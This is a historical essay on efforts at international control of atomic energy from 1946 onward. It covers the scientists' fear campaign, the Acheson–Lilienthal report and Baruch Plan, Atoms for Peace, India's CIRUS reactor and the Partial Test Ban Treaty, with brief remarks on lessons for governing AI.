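The movement's best-known book was *One World or None*, a collection of essays that came out in March 1946 and sold about 100,000 copies. Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and Urey were among the contributors. In his essay, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima for the Army, described what the same sort of bomb would do to Manhattan. He moved the injuries he had seen or heard about in Japan to streets his readers knew, which was more honest than inventing a death toll and probably more frightening.

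Two months later Einstein became chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the campaign. In its statement of purpose, the committee claimed that bombs would become cheap and plentiful, that there was no defence against them, that other nations would learn to make them, and that if war came they would be used and would end civilisation. It said the only solution was international control and, eventually, the elimination of war. Boyer found a copy among the papers of his father, a businessman with little interest in politics, who had underlined parts of it.

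The Doomsday Clock appeared in 1947, when the *Bulletin* became a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight. She said later that she chose the time because it looked good. After the Soviet test of 1949, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, Rabinowitch moved the hands four minutes closer to midnight. The clock was now being used to measure danger, though nobody had defined what a minute stood for.

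The scientists also promised benefits. Bohr had told Roosevelt that atomic energy would in the long run revolutionise industry and transport. Franck and his colleagues expected power stations, large engineering works and a great supply of radioactive materials, which would turn the wartime spending into "a boon". Journalists close to the government were much less restrained. Kirkus Reviews noted in its review of Boyer's earlier history of the period, *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), that forecasts of the time ranged from atomic cars to the end of the human race.

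These promises limited what the scientists could propose. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that people who expected great benefits from atomic energy could not simply ask for a ban. They had to find a way for countries to run reactors without making bombs, although both used the same materials. The French had faced a similar difficulty with airliners in 1932, but they were dealing with an industry that already existed.

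### World government, by consent or by threat

Many campaigners saw control of atomic energy as only a beginning. Even a perfect inspection system might collapse once a war began, and both sides could then start making bombs. They therefore thought the only real safety lay in abolishing war, which seemed to require a world government with an army stronger than any nation's. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, made this case within days of Hiroshima in an editorial called "Modern Man Is Obsolete". H. G. Wells had imagined a world government forming after an atomic war, but Cousins and his allies wanted to establish one without such a war.

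In a poll of August 1946, 54% of Americans favoured turning the United Nations into a world government with power over the armed forces of all nations, including their own, and 24% were against. It is hard to know how seriously people meant this. The previous autumn, about 70% had told pollsters that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb to itself, and people who opposed sharing the secret were unlikely to accept giving up control of the country's armed forces.

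The Soviet Union had no interest in joining a world government. In 1947 Einstein suggested that other countries might form a partial one that the Soviet Union could join later. Four leading Soviet scientists answered that world government was a cover for the world supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They were following the official line, but they had some reason for suspicion. American allies made up most of the United Nations, so the Soviet government could expect to lose most votes.

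The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the same world authority and was prepared to threaten war to get it. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued, in various forms, that without such an authority another great war would come sooner or later, and that it would destroy civilisation once both sides had atomic bombs. He thought the West could win while only the United States had them, and that it should therefore invite the Soviet Union into an international authority and threaten war if the Soviets refused. Russell expected Stalin to give way. In a private letter of 1948 he accepted that, if Stalin did not, the Red Army would overrun Western Europe and do damage that no later victory could undo, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting.

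Each step of Russell's argument follows from the one before, but the premise that a great war was certain is weak. Only that premise makes a terrible war now look better than waiting. The threat was also weaker than Russell supposed. The United States had about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, probably too few to stop the Soviet army. Bohr had already made the main political objection in 1945, when he warned that a great nation would not submit to coercion. A Soviet government under threat would have had a strong reason to speed up work on its own bomb.

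Russell later denied having held this view, but admitted it in a 1959 television interview, saying that a threat was no use unless one was prepared to carry it out. By then he had helped write the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which appealed to both sides to give up war.

### Where the fear went

Some of the campaign's critics shared its aims. Bohr disliked the emphasis on horror and wanted to talk about what nations could gain by cooperating. The historian Lewis Mumford thought that audiences would stop listening. David Lilienthal, who had helped write the American plan for international control, complained in 1947 that the public had lived for two years on "almost nothing else but horror stories". He argued that terrified people cannot think, and that fear was "an unreliable ally" because nobody could be sure it would lead to anything good. Boyer notes that Lilienthal had tactical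 reasons for preferring a cheerful message. By then he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which was making atomic bombs and was also supposed to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Lilienthal seems to have been right about the unreliability. The campaign may well have made Americans more uneasy about the bomb. In September 1945, 17% told Gallup that its development had been a bad thing, and by October 1947, 38% did. Relations with the Soviet Union had also worsened in those two years, so the campaign does not explain the whole increase. But this unease did not make people want to give up the bomb. In the summer of 1949, before the news of the Soviet test, about 70% of Americans opposed a promise not to use atomic weapons first.

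*By the Bomb's Early Light* follows this change from 1945 to 1950, by which time Americans relied on the weapon they had dreaded to protect them. Many of the scientists had worn themselves out by 1947 and gone back to their laboratories. When Truman approved work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a large majority of the public supported him. Boyer argues in *Fallout* that the scientists had helped to bring this about by convincing people that atomic war would be unimaginably terrible, which led many to conclude that their country should have the most bombs.

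His strongest evidence comes from Rabinowitch, who wrote in a bleak editorial of January 1951 that scientists had tried "to frighten men into rationality" and had instead frightened many of them into "abject fear or blind hatred". Rabinowitch thought the public had learned how destructive the bomb was, but not that negotiation offered the best way out.

The campaign's content makes this believable. The scientists feared the technology itself, whoever held it, but they illustrated the danger with burning American cities, which implied an attacker. Even the Franck Report had warned of a Pearl Harbor multiplied a thousand times. By 1947 the Soviet Union was the only country most readers could think of that might launch such an attack, so a story meant to make them fear atomic weapons could just as easily make them fear the Soviets.

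Boyer goes too far when he writes that the arms race was "rooted in" the terror that the scientists had cultivated. Most Americans already wanted to keep the bomb to themselves in the autumn of 1945, before the campaign had properly started. An early report in the *Bulletin*, which Scoop's *I told you so you damned fools* quotes, linked this wish to a belief that Russia could not be relied on to be friendly. The size of the American stockpile was a closely held secret, and officials did not need a frightened public to enlarge it. Stalin had sped up his own programme after Hiroshima for reasons unrelated to the scientists' campaign. Boyer himself acknowledges that Soviet policy and American anti-communism also weakened the scientists' movement. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the campaign failed to turn fear into lasting support for international control and left behind a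 fear that advocates of a bigger arsenal could use.

The campaigners answered that keeping quiet would have been worse. They had a good case. The government was not telling the public the truth about radiation, and if the scientists had said nothing, Americans would have learned about it mainly from people who were denying its effects. In September 1945 the Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett reported from Hiroshima that people whom the blast had not injured were dying of a mysterious "atomic plague". American officers in Tokyo told him that he had fallen for Japanese propaganda. A week later the *New York Times* printed the same denial under the byline of William Laurence, who was also the Manhattan Project's official reporter.

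The scientists could also point to some results. Their lobbying helped put atomic energy in the United States under a civilian commission in 1946, although Boyer thinks this created only the appearance of civilian control. More surprisingly, international control became official American policy the same year. Zaidi and Dafoe take this as evidence that radical proposals can win wide support, including from hard-headed officials, when a technology seems dangerous enough. They add that such support can be "tenuous and cynical".

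But this answer only justifies telling people about the danger. It does not show that the scientists had to scare them as much as possible, and Bohr and Lilienthal spoke in public too. The scientists could fairly say that they were not pretending. Urey was frightened, and an accurate account of Hiroshima would frighten people however calmly it was told. Rabinowitch never decided that he should have kept silent, and he went on editing the *Bulletin* until his death in 1973.

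## The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, 1946–1949

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy, and the American government needed a plan to bring to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to write one, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Three others were executives in the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The fifth, Oppenheimer, was the main author of what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

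Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) admit in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they began in low spirits, expecting to list a few options with their weaknesses and recommend nothing. After about seven weeks they agreed unanimously on a plan. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June.

### Why inspection would not be enough

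Most people who had thought about controlling the bomb wanted states to outlaw it and let international inspectors check that they complied. The consultants started with the same idea. But making fuel for power stations involves most of the same work as making bombs, including mining and refining uranium and running the same kinds of plant. If countries were allowed to do all of this for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge a country's purposes, and other countries would be relying on its government's word.

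The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. One estimate was that a single plant separating the explosive form of uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, and compared the likely applicants to the men who had joined squads to enforce Prohibition.

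They worried about suspicion as well. A government that thinks its neighbour is cheating has a good reason to start cheating itself, and inspectors who constantly questioned a country's good faith would not calm anyone down. These were objections to inspection as the only safeguard. The consultants still wanted inspectors, but with an easier job. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own themselves, which is close to the arrangement they rejected.)

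### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed to stop countries from doing the dangerous work and give it to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, whatever the ore was for. Inspectors would therefore only have to find out whether such a mine or plant existed, not what a country intended to do with it.

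The idea depended on having few raw materials to watch. Uranium was the only natural substance that could keep a chain reaction going, and thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only in special conditions. The consultants set aside fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, as impossible on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States set off a fusion explosion six years later, but starting it required a fission bomb, so controlling uranium would have covered fusion weapons too. The mistake about geology was bigger because, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, uranium had turned out by the 1950s to be too common for anyone to control all the mines.

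The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, or if someone could easily alter it to do so. These problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building a weapon with the plutonium or uranium.

| Activity | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, less strictly, thorium) | The Authority |
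| Separating uranium-235 | The Authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on "denatured" fuel | Countries, under licence |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Countries, under licence and with some supervision |

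The consultants wanted the Authority to study bombs so that it would discover any new and easier way of making one before a government did. They also expected it to reclassify activities as safe or dangerous as knowledge changed.

The Authority would lease out the fuel for licensed reactors. To make that fuel, it would have to run large reactors of its own. These would also produce about as much power as the licensed reactors, so an international monopoly would own about half of the world's atomic power. The Authority's engineers would visit the licensed reactors to advise their operators, and the consultants thought these visitors would notice more than official inspectors could. If the Authority suspected secret work somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to allow access, but the consultants did not say what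 would happen if the government refused.

### If a country seized a plant

The French had proposed international ownership of large airliners in 1932, but could not explain what would stop a government from seizing the ones on its own soil. The consultants had the same problem. They admitted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the country around it, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

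The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had many more than its rivals. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and could seize the ones on theirs. A government would therefore gain little from a seizure and have less reason to try. In *The Baruch Plan*, his opening speech to the UN commission, Baruch (1946) estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Authority could lengthen the warning time by keeping its stocks of bomb material small and designing plants that were hard to misuse.

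If the plan collapsed, then, the world would have the arms race it had tried to avoid, but with a more even start. Only the United States had such plants in 1946, so to create this balance the Authority would have to build some in countries that had none, presumably including the Soviet Union. The consultants said openly that countries which feared the United States could feel safe only once this had happened. The balance would give less protection to countries too small to have a plant, which would have to hope that a larger country came to their aid.

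### Denatured fuel

The consultants relied on an idea the Franck Report had mentioned, which was to dilute bomb material with another isotope to make reactor fuel. They called this denaturing. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. The consultants wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from the mixture without first removing the added isotope, which would take complex plants and a lot of skill. Because of this, they were willing to let countries run power reactors.

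Time called this the "heart & soul" of the report, and the public apparently took it to mean that scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. In April General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, called together some of its scientists to clear this up. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and one of the other consultants, signed a statement that appeared in a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. Without good evidence that no such plants existed, they thought it unwise to count on even a year. They added that in some cases a bomb made from denatured fuel would still work but be much weaker.

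The twelve were right that the consultants had never relied on denaturing alone, but the original claim was too strong, especially for plutonium. The added isotope gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but a skilled designer can still make a very destructive bomb. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium. Denaturing works better for uranium, and most power reactors today run on uranium that is too dilute for a bomb. However, the plants that can enrich it further are now much smaller than the wartime ones. The consultants had warned that the size of those wartime plants was not "a law of nature". If the Authority had existed, it would probably have had to reclassify plutonium-fuelled power reactors as dangerous, leaving countries with less of the industry that the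 consultants had promised them.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946. He was 75, had advised presidents since the First World War, and was well liked in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty. He kept the Authority and most of its powers in his plan, but he was vaguer than the consultants about whether it would own every mine. He also said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

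Baruch's main addition to the Acheson–Lilienthal report was punishment. The report described "danger signals" that would give other countries time to act, but said little about what they would do. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance, as certain and immediate as possible, for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He suggested that individuals could be tried, as Nazi leaders were being tried at Nuremberg.

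Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, including action against itself. Baruch therefore insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic agreement.

The consultants wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, take over production plants later and leave weapons until the end. They left the timing of an end to American bomb production to negotiation, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop at the outset. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones, once a system of control was working effectively and the punishments were in place. The earlier plan had already allowed for an American monopoly during the transition, but Baruch made it explicit and added the punishments as a condition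 for ending it.

Summerscales contrasts Baruch's reliance on enforcement with the "trust-based regulation" of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. This is unfair to the report's consultants, who rejected a simple ban because it relied on trust. They expected a country to be deterred from cheating because its rivals also had nuclear plants, whereas Baruch relied on the fear of punishment.

The clause barring vetoes on punishment was probably a bad bargain. To punish the Soviet Union or the United States for making bombs, other countries would have had to go to war, and they were unlikely to do that because of a UN vote. If they were willing to fight, a veto could not stop them. The UN commission later noted in its report, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence under the Charter. So the clause added little force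 against a great power, yet it required the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where it expected to lose most votes. Baruch's best defence was that Americans would never have accepted a treaty that let an offender veto its own punishment.

### "The quick and the dead"

Baruch opened his speech on 14 June by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a biblical phrase in which "the quick" means the living. He said that success would bring salvation, but that if they failed they would have "damned every man to be the slave of Fear". He ended with Abraham Lincoln's phrase "the last, best hope of earth".

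In between, Baruch made a more interesting argument, that fear would not keep the peace by itself. He said terror had never stopped anyone from using a weapon, whereas Nobel had thought weapons could become too terrible to use. People had found a defence against each earlier weapon in time, but Baruch saw no adequate defence against this one, so there had to be a law and someone to enforce it. This is a respectable case for an Authority with powers of punishment, and he could have made it without the language of damnation.

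Baruch's speech expressed as much hope as fear. He quoted a declaration of November 1945 in which the American, British and Canadian leaders conceded that no safeguards were guaranteed to stop a country bent on aggression, and said that the only complete protection was to prevent war. Baruch accepted this and hoped that atomic control would be the first step toward preventing war. He argued that a man who can say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet.

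But Baruch also came close to making this hope a condition. He said that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it needed a guarantee of safety against atomic bombs, germs, gas and perhaps war itself. If he meant this literally, the United States could have kept its bombs until there were no more wars. He may well have been carried away, since he did not repeat the demand in his list of measures. Even so, a Soviet diplomat looking for a reason to distrust the offer would have found one in it.

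Baruch's opening choice between world peace and world destruction caused a similar problem. He called his plan a basis for discussion and invited criticism, but the choice left out governments that liked the Authority and disliked the veto clause. He even suggested that people who saw only emptiness in the plan were looking at their own reflection.

The delegates applauded warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* also reported much private grumbling about the veto. The Spectator (1946) thought there had been "just room for one more great speech" on the bomb's horrors and promises, and called for a truce so people could study the facts.

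### Ban first, inspect later

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed a treaty banning states from making or using atomic weapons. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Gromyko also wanted countries to share scientific information and discuss control of the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

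Gromyko wanted the bombs gone before there was any control, which reversed the American order, in which control had to be working before the United States gave up its bombs. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the Soviet Union would have lost nothing in the first three months. Its own secret bomb project could also have continued if Stalin chose to break the treaty, since nobody would have been checking.

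In July Gromyko told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported his view that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, and that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have had a veto, could impose sanctions if necessary. He had a point about the limits of inspection, and the American consultants agreed. But they had concluded that countries needed a stronger safeguard than inspection, and his proposal was weaker.

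The commission argued for months and made little progress. Its majority concluded that a ban had to be part of a treaty that also set up inspection and control. Gromyko explained the majority's reasoning in a telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946), so misunderstanding does not explain the Soviet position. At the end of the month, the commission approved a report along Baruch's lines, including the ban on vetoes. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

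The vote had no practical effect, because the report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Wu (1972) traces the slow decline of the talks in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted deadlock. The members suspended discussions in November 1949, about two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

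### Why it failed

Each side had something real to fear. American troops were leaving Europe quickly while Soviet troops stayed, so officials in Washington saw the bomb as a substitute for an army. Stalin's government kept far more than its weapons secret, and under the plan foreigners would run the most important new industry in his country and travel around it looking for uranium.

The American monopoly made this worse. During the transition the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and stop its own work, while the United States still had bombs. If the plan broke down halfway, the Soviets would have lost years. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had promised Americans that in such a breakdown the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The consultants needed this promise to win support at home, but the report was on public sale for 20 cents, so Soviet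 officials could read it too.

Secrecy caused trouble on both sides. The consultants had argued that the UN commission could not begin its work unless the United States told it more about atomic energy. Acheson's committee estimated that these first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival a year at most. But in August 1946 Congress passed and Truman signed a law that forbade officials to share atomic information with any other country, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Oppenheimer later complained that American politicians called for openness while guarding their own secrets. The Soviet government was also secretly building its own bomb, with help from its spies.

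Domestic politics also made it hard for Baruch to compromise, since he needed a treaty the Senate would approve. He seems not to have wanted to compromise much anyway. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". Estimates of how long that would remain true varied. Groves thought the Soviets needed another decade or two. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading science advisers, had predicted in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most. Their estimate was much closer, but people who believed Groves saw little reason to compromise.

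Many of the American consultants and scientists were clearly sincere about international control, but the government's sincerity is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it had given up whatever hope it had of international control by the middle of 1946, at about the time Baruch presented the plan. On 1 July, two weeks after his speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. Oppenheimer came to see the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. But if the Soviet Union had accepted it, Truman would have found it very embarrassing to back out.

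The Soviet offer looks no more sincere. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents from the Soviet side, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The first Soviet test was still three years away in 1946, so Williams exaggerates when he explains Stalin's refusal partly by saying that he was close to having his own bomb. But Stalin's scientists started their first reactor on 25 December, a few days before the vote, and he showed no sign of wanting to stop them.

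Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This seems right, though the causes were not equally important. Even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause, Stalin would still have had to let an international body run plants on Soviet soil. International ownership of the plants and the American monopoly during the transition stages were both already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and either would probably have been enough to make the plan fail. Summerscales notes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the report and immediately rejected Baruch's version. This is weak evidence that Baruch ruined a good chance, because the report was not yet an official offer and showing interest in it committed nobody to anything.

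Zaidi and Dafoe found that extreme danger can win "tenuous and cynical" support for a radical scheme, and Groves is a good example. He signed the letter from Acheson's committee that called the plan "a definitely hopeful approach". He expected the American monopoly to last up to twenty years, so he risked little by backing a slow plan that protected it until the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that support from such hard-headed people may be crucial if a scheme is to become policy. They also found that people backed international control for quite different reasons, and that officials muddled through on poor information more often than they followed a strategy.

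They are careful about how much they conclude from this, because it is one case and historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one. They chose it with AI in mind, but point out that private companies lead AI development and that governments would find it harder to verify what others were doing. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that nobody can yet see a similar point for AI.

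### Fear, hope and humbler plans

Most of the restrictive parts of the design came from the fear that some government would try to cheat. These included the international monopoly on dangerous work, the treatment of anyone else's mining as a warning sign, the even spread of plants among countries, and Baruch's penalties. The order of the stages came from a different fear, that the United States would lose its lead to a rival.

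Hope explains the rest. The consultants thought that good scientists would join an organisation that built power stations and looked for cancer treatments, but would avoid one that only policed people. The organisation needed them because only good scientists could recognise a new route to the bomb. The promise of atomic power was therefore part of the security system as well as a reward for joining it.

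That promise also made the problem harder. If nobody had been allowed to run large reactors or separation plants, there would have been no plants to seize and no fuel to denature. The consultants rejected suggestions to suppress the whole field because they thought nobody could stop the search for knowledge and they expected great benefits. But no power station ran on atomic energy in 1946, and the consultants did not expect licensed power reactors for several years. So a temporary halt to large plants would have reduced the world's electricity supply very little.

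Something like that would have spared the Soviet Union foreign managers and a fight over the veto, but it would have raised other problems. A halt that left the United States with its bombs would have kept the Soviet Union behind. A halt that included destroying the bombs would have been close to Gromyko's plan, which Washington would not accept without inspection. A promise not to use atomic bombs, on the model of the Geneva Protocol, would have needed no inspectors, but it would have taken away the weapon that American officials were counting on to balance the Soviet army. Before August 1949 it was very hard to write a limit that treated the two countries equally, because only the United States had atomic bombs.

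Bush had drafted a more gradual plan in November 1945, which would have begun with exchanges of basic science and added inspection later. An agreement on that scale might have been possible. Wu criticises the United States for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Oppenheimer thought the Americans should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level instead of leaving the matter to a UN commission. Such talks could have produced some scientific exchanges and perhaps given each government a clearer idea of what the other feared. They would almost certainly not have prevented the Soviet bomb, which Stalin had decided to build before Baruch gave his speech.

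## From Atoms for Peace to SALT: limited agreements, 1953–1972

The United States kept promoting the Baruch Plan for several years after the Soviet test of 1949, although it made little sense once two countries had the bomb. As *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) recounts, President Truman recognised this in his last year in office and asked a panel under Oppenheimer to recommend a new course. The panel reported in January 1953, the month Dwight Eisenhower became president. Over the next twenty years, governments mostly stopped trying to abolish nuclear weapons or hand them to an international body. Instead they limited specific things such as tests or missile launchers, usually because of a particular fear.

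### Atoms for Peace

Oppenheimer's panel had advised the government to tell Americans more about the arms race, and Eisenhower's staff spent much of 1953 trying to write a speech that did so. Eisenhower found the early drafts too frightening and wanted the speech to offer some hope as well.

Eisenhower gave the finished speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December. According to the text in the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he said that the United States had set off 42 test explosions, and that a single air group could now deliver more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in the Second World War. He warned that other countries, "possibly all others", would learn to make such weapons, and that no defence could guarantee the safety of any city.

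Eisenhower then proposed that the countries with atomic programmes each give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and share it out for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". Governments would give up much less than under Baruch's plan, because they would keep their mines, plants and vetoes. Eisenhower thought it a great virtue that the work could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

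He also hoped that the contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles. The effect of a contribution depended on the size of each country's stockpile, and two days later he noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Soviet officials could make the same calculation. The two countries never made the joint contributions, as a critical essay in Persuasion points out, and the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Oppenheimer had rightly called the programme's connection to disarmament sentimental and illusory.

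The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being when its statute took effect on 29 July 1957. Eighty-two states had taken part in the conference that approved the statute, according to the IAEA's *Ten Years Old*. The statute requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its inspectors could check only the aid that went through the agency and whatever else governments invited them to check. A country that built its own reactor, or bought one from a friendly government, did not have to admit the inspectors.

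A little of the 1946 design survived. The agency may own plants, and it must spread any bomb material it stores among different regions so that no country holds too much. In practice it stored very little, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. In 1957 most members were drawn mainly by the technology, whereas people who now call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have the inspectors in mind.

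### India's reactor

In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor. The United States agreed the next year to supply heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The agreements did not provide for IAEA inspections. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, India first extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in 1964.

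On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Most of the plutonium came from CIRUS, according to the Nuclear Museum. India could argue that it had kept its promise, since some American scientists had once wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosives. But the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not regard any nuclear explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, according to Schneider's declassified cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. Canada's atomic regulators had also concluded by 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Even so, the test surprised Washington. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* attributes this partly to the low priority policymakers had given India.

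American officials had known from the start that civilian nuclear programmes could help countries build weapons. In 1957 the CIA reported that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme. Potter concludes in *Atoms for Peace Program* that Eisenhower's policy sped up the spread of weapons by making it easier for some states to pursue them. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* says observers still argue over whether it did.

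Some of the charges go too far. The essay in Persuasion lists Britain and Russia among the countries that used "peaceful" plants to make bombs, but both had tested bombs before Eisenhower's speech. India is a much stronger case. It had capable scientists and might well have built a bomb without foreign help, though almost certainly later. Canada and the United States gave that help in exchange for a promise, but they and India had not agreed on what the promise meant.

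### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to about six million tons of TNT and got fifteen million, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap and other islands, and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

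Until then most people had feared that an enemy might drop the bomb. Fallout came from peacetime tests, including their own government's, and also reached countries that had no part in the Cold War. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

Bertrand Russell, who a few years earlier had been willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war, responded to the Bravo test with an appeal to both sides. Einstein signed it shortly before his death in April 1955, and Russell presented it in London that July with the names of eleven scientists and thinkers. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might kill everyone, most of them slowly, through radiation. It offered readers a choice between "a new Paradise" and "the risk of universal death".

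Like the campaigners for world government in the 1940s, the manifesto's signatories doubted that a ban on hydrogen bombs would survive the outbreak of a war, so they wanted governments to renounce war itself. They still supported a ban as a first step, because it would reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Governments did not renounce war, but the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met from 1957 onwards and discussed, among other things, how to detect nuclear tests.

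A test ban was a much smaller demand, and it gained support as scientists found strontium-90 from the explosions in milk and children's teeth. The body absorbs strontium-90 like calcium. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition for a ban signed by more than 11,000 scientists. That autumn the nuclear powers began negotiating and stopped testing, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed.

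The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders keener to reach agreements. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history for American diplomats, treats the crisis as the first impetus for real nuclear arms control. This is a slight exaggeration, since the test-ban talks were already four years old, but the crisis did lead directly to one agreement. At the height of the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the Soviet ambassador had relied on a telegraph company's bicycle messenger. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a "hotline", a direct teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington, to prevent a war by mistake. It limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, so there was little to argue about.

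In July American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the parties could detect from outside each other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not always detect and which produced little fallout.

The treaty worked well as a public health measure, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. But it hardly slowed the arms race. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, almost all of them underground. The historian Paul Boyer has argued that the treaty also helped to end the mass movement against the bomb, because people had been protesting largely about fallout and, for them, the treaty had solved the problem.

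### General and complete disarmament

In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union approved the most ambitious text of these years, a joint statement of principles for "general and complete disarmament". John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, issued it. States would disband their armies, close their bases and destroy their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, keeping only the forces needed to maintain order at home and contribute to a UN peace force. An international organisation would inspect everything in stages, and no state could veto its inspections. The General Assembly welcomed the principles that December.

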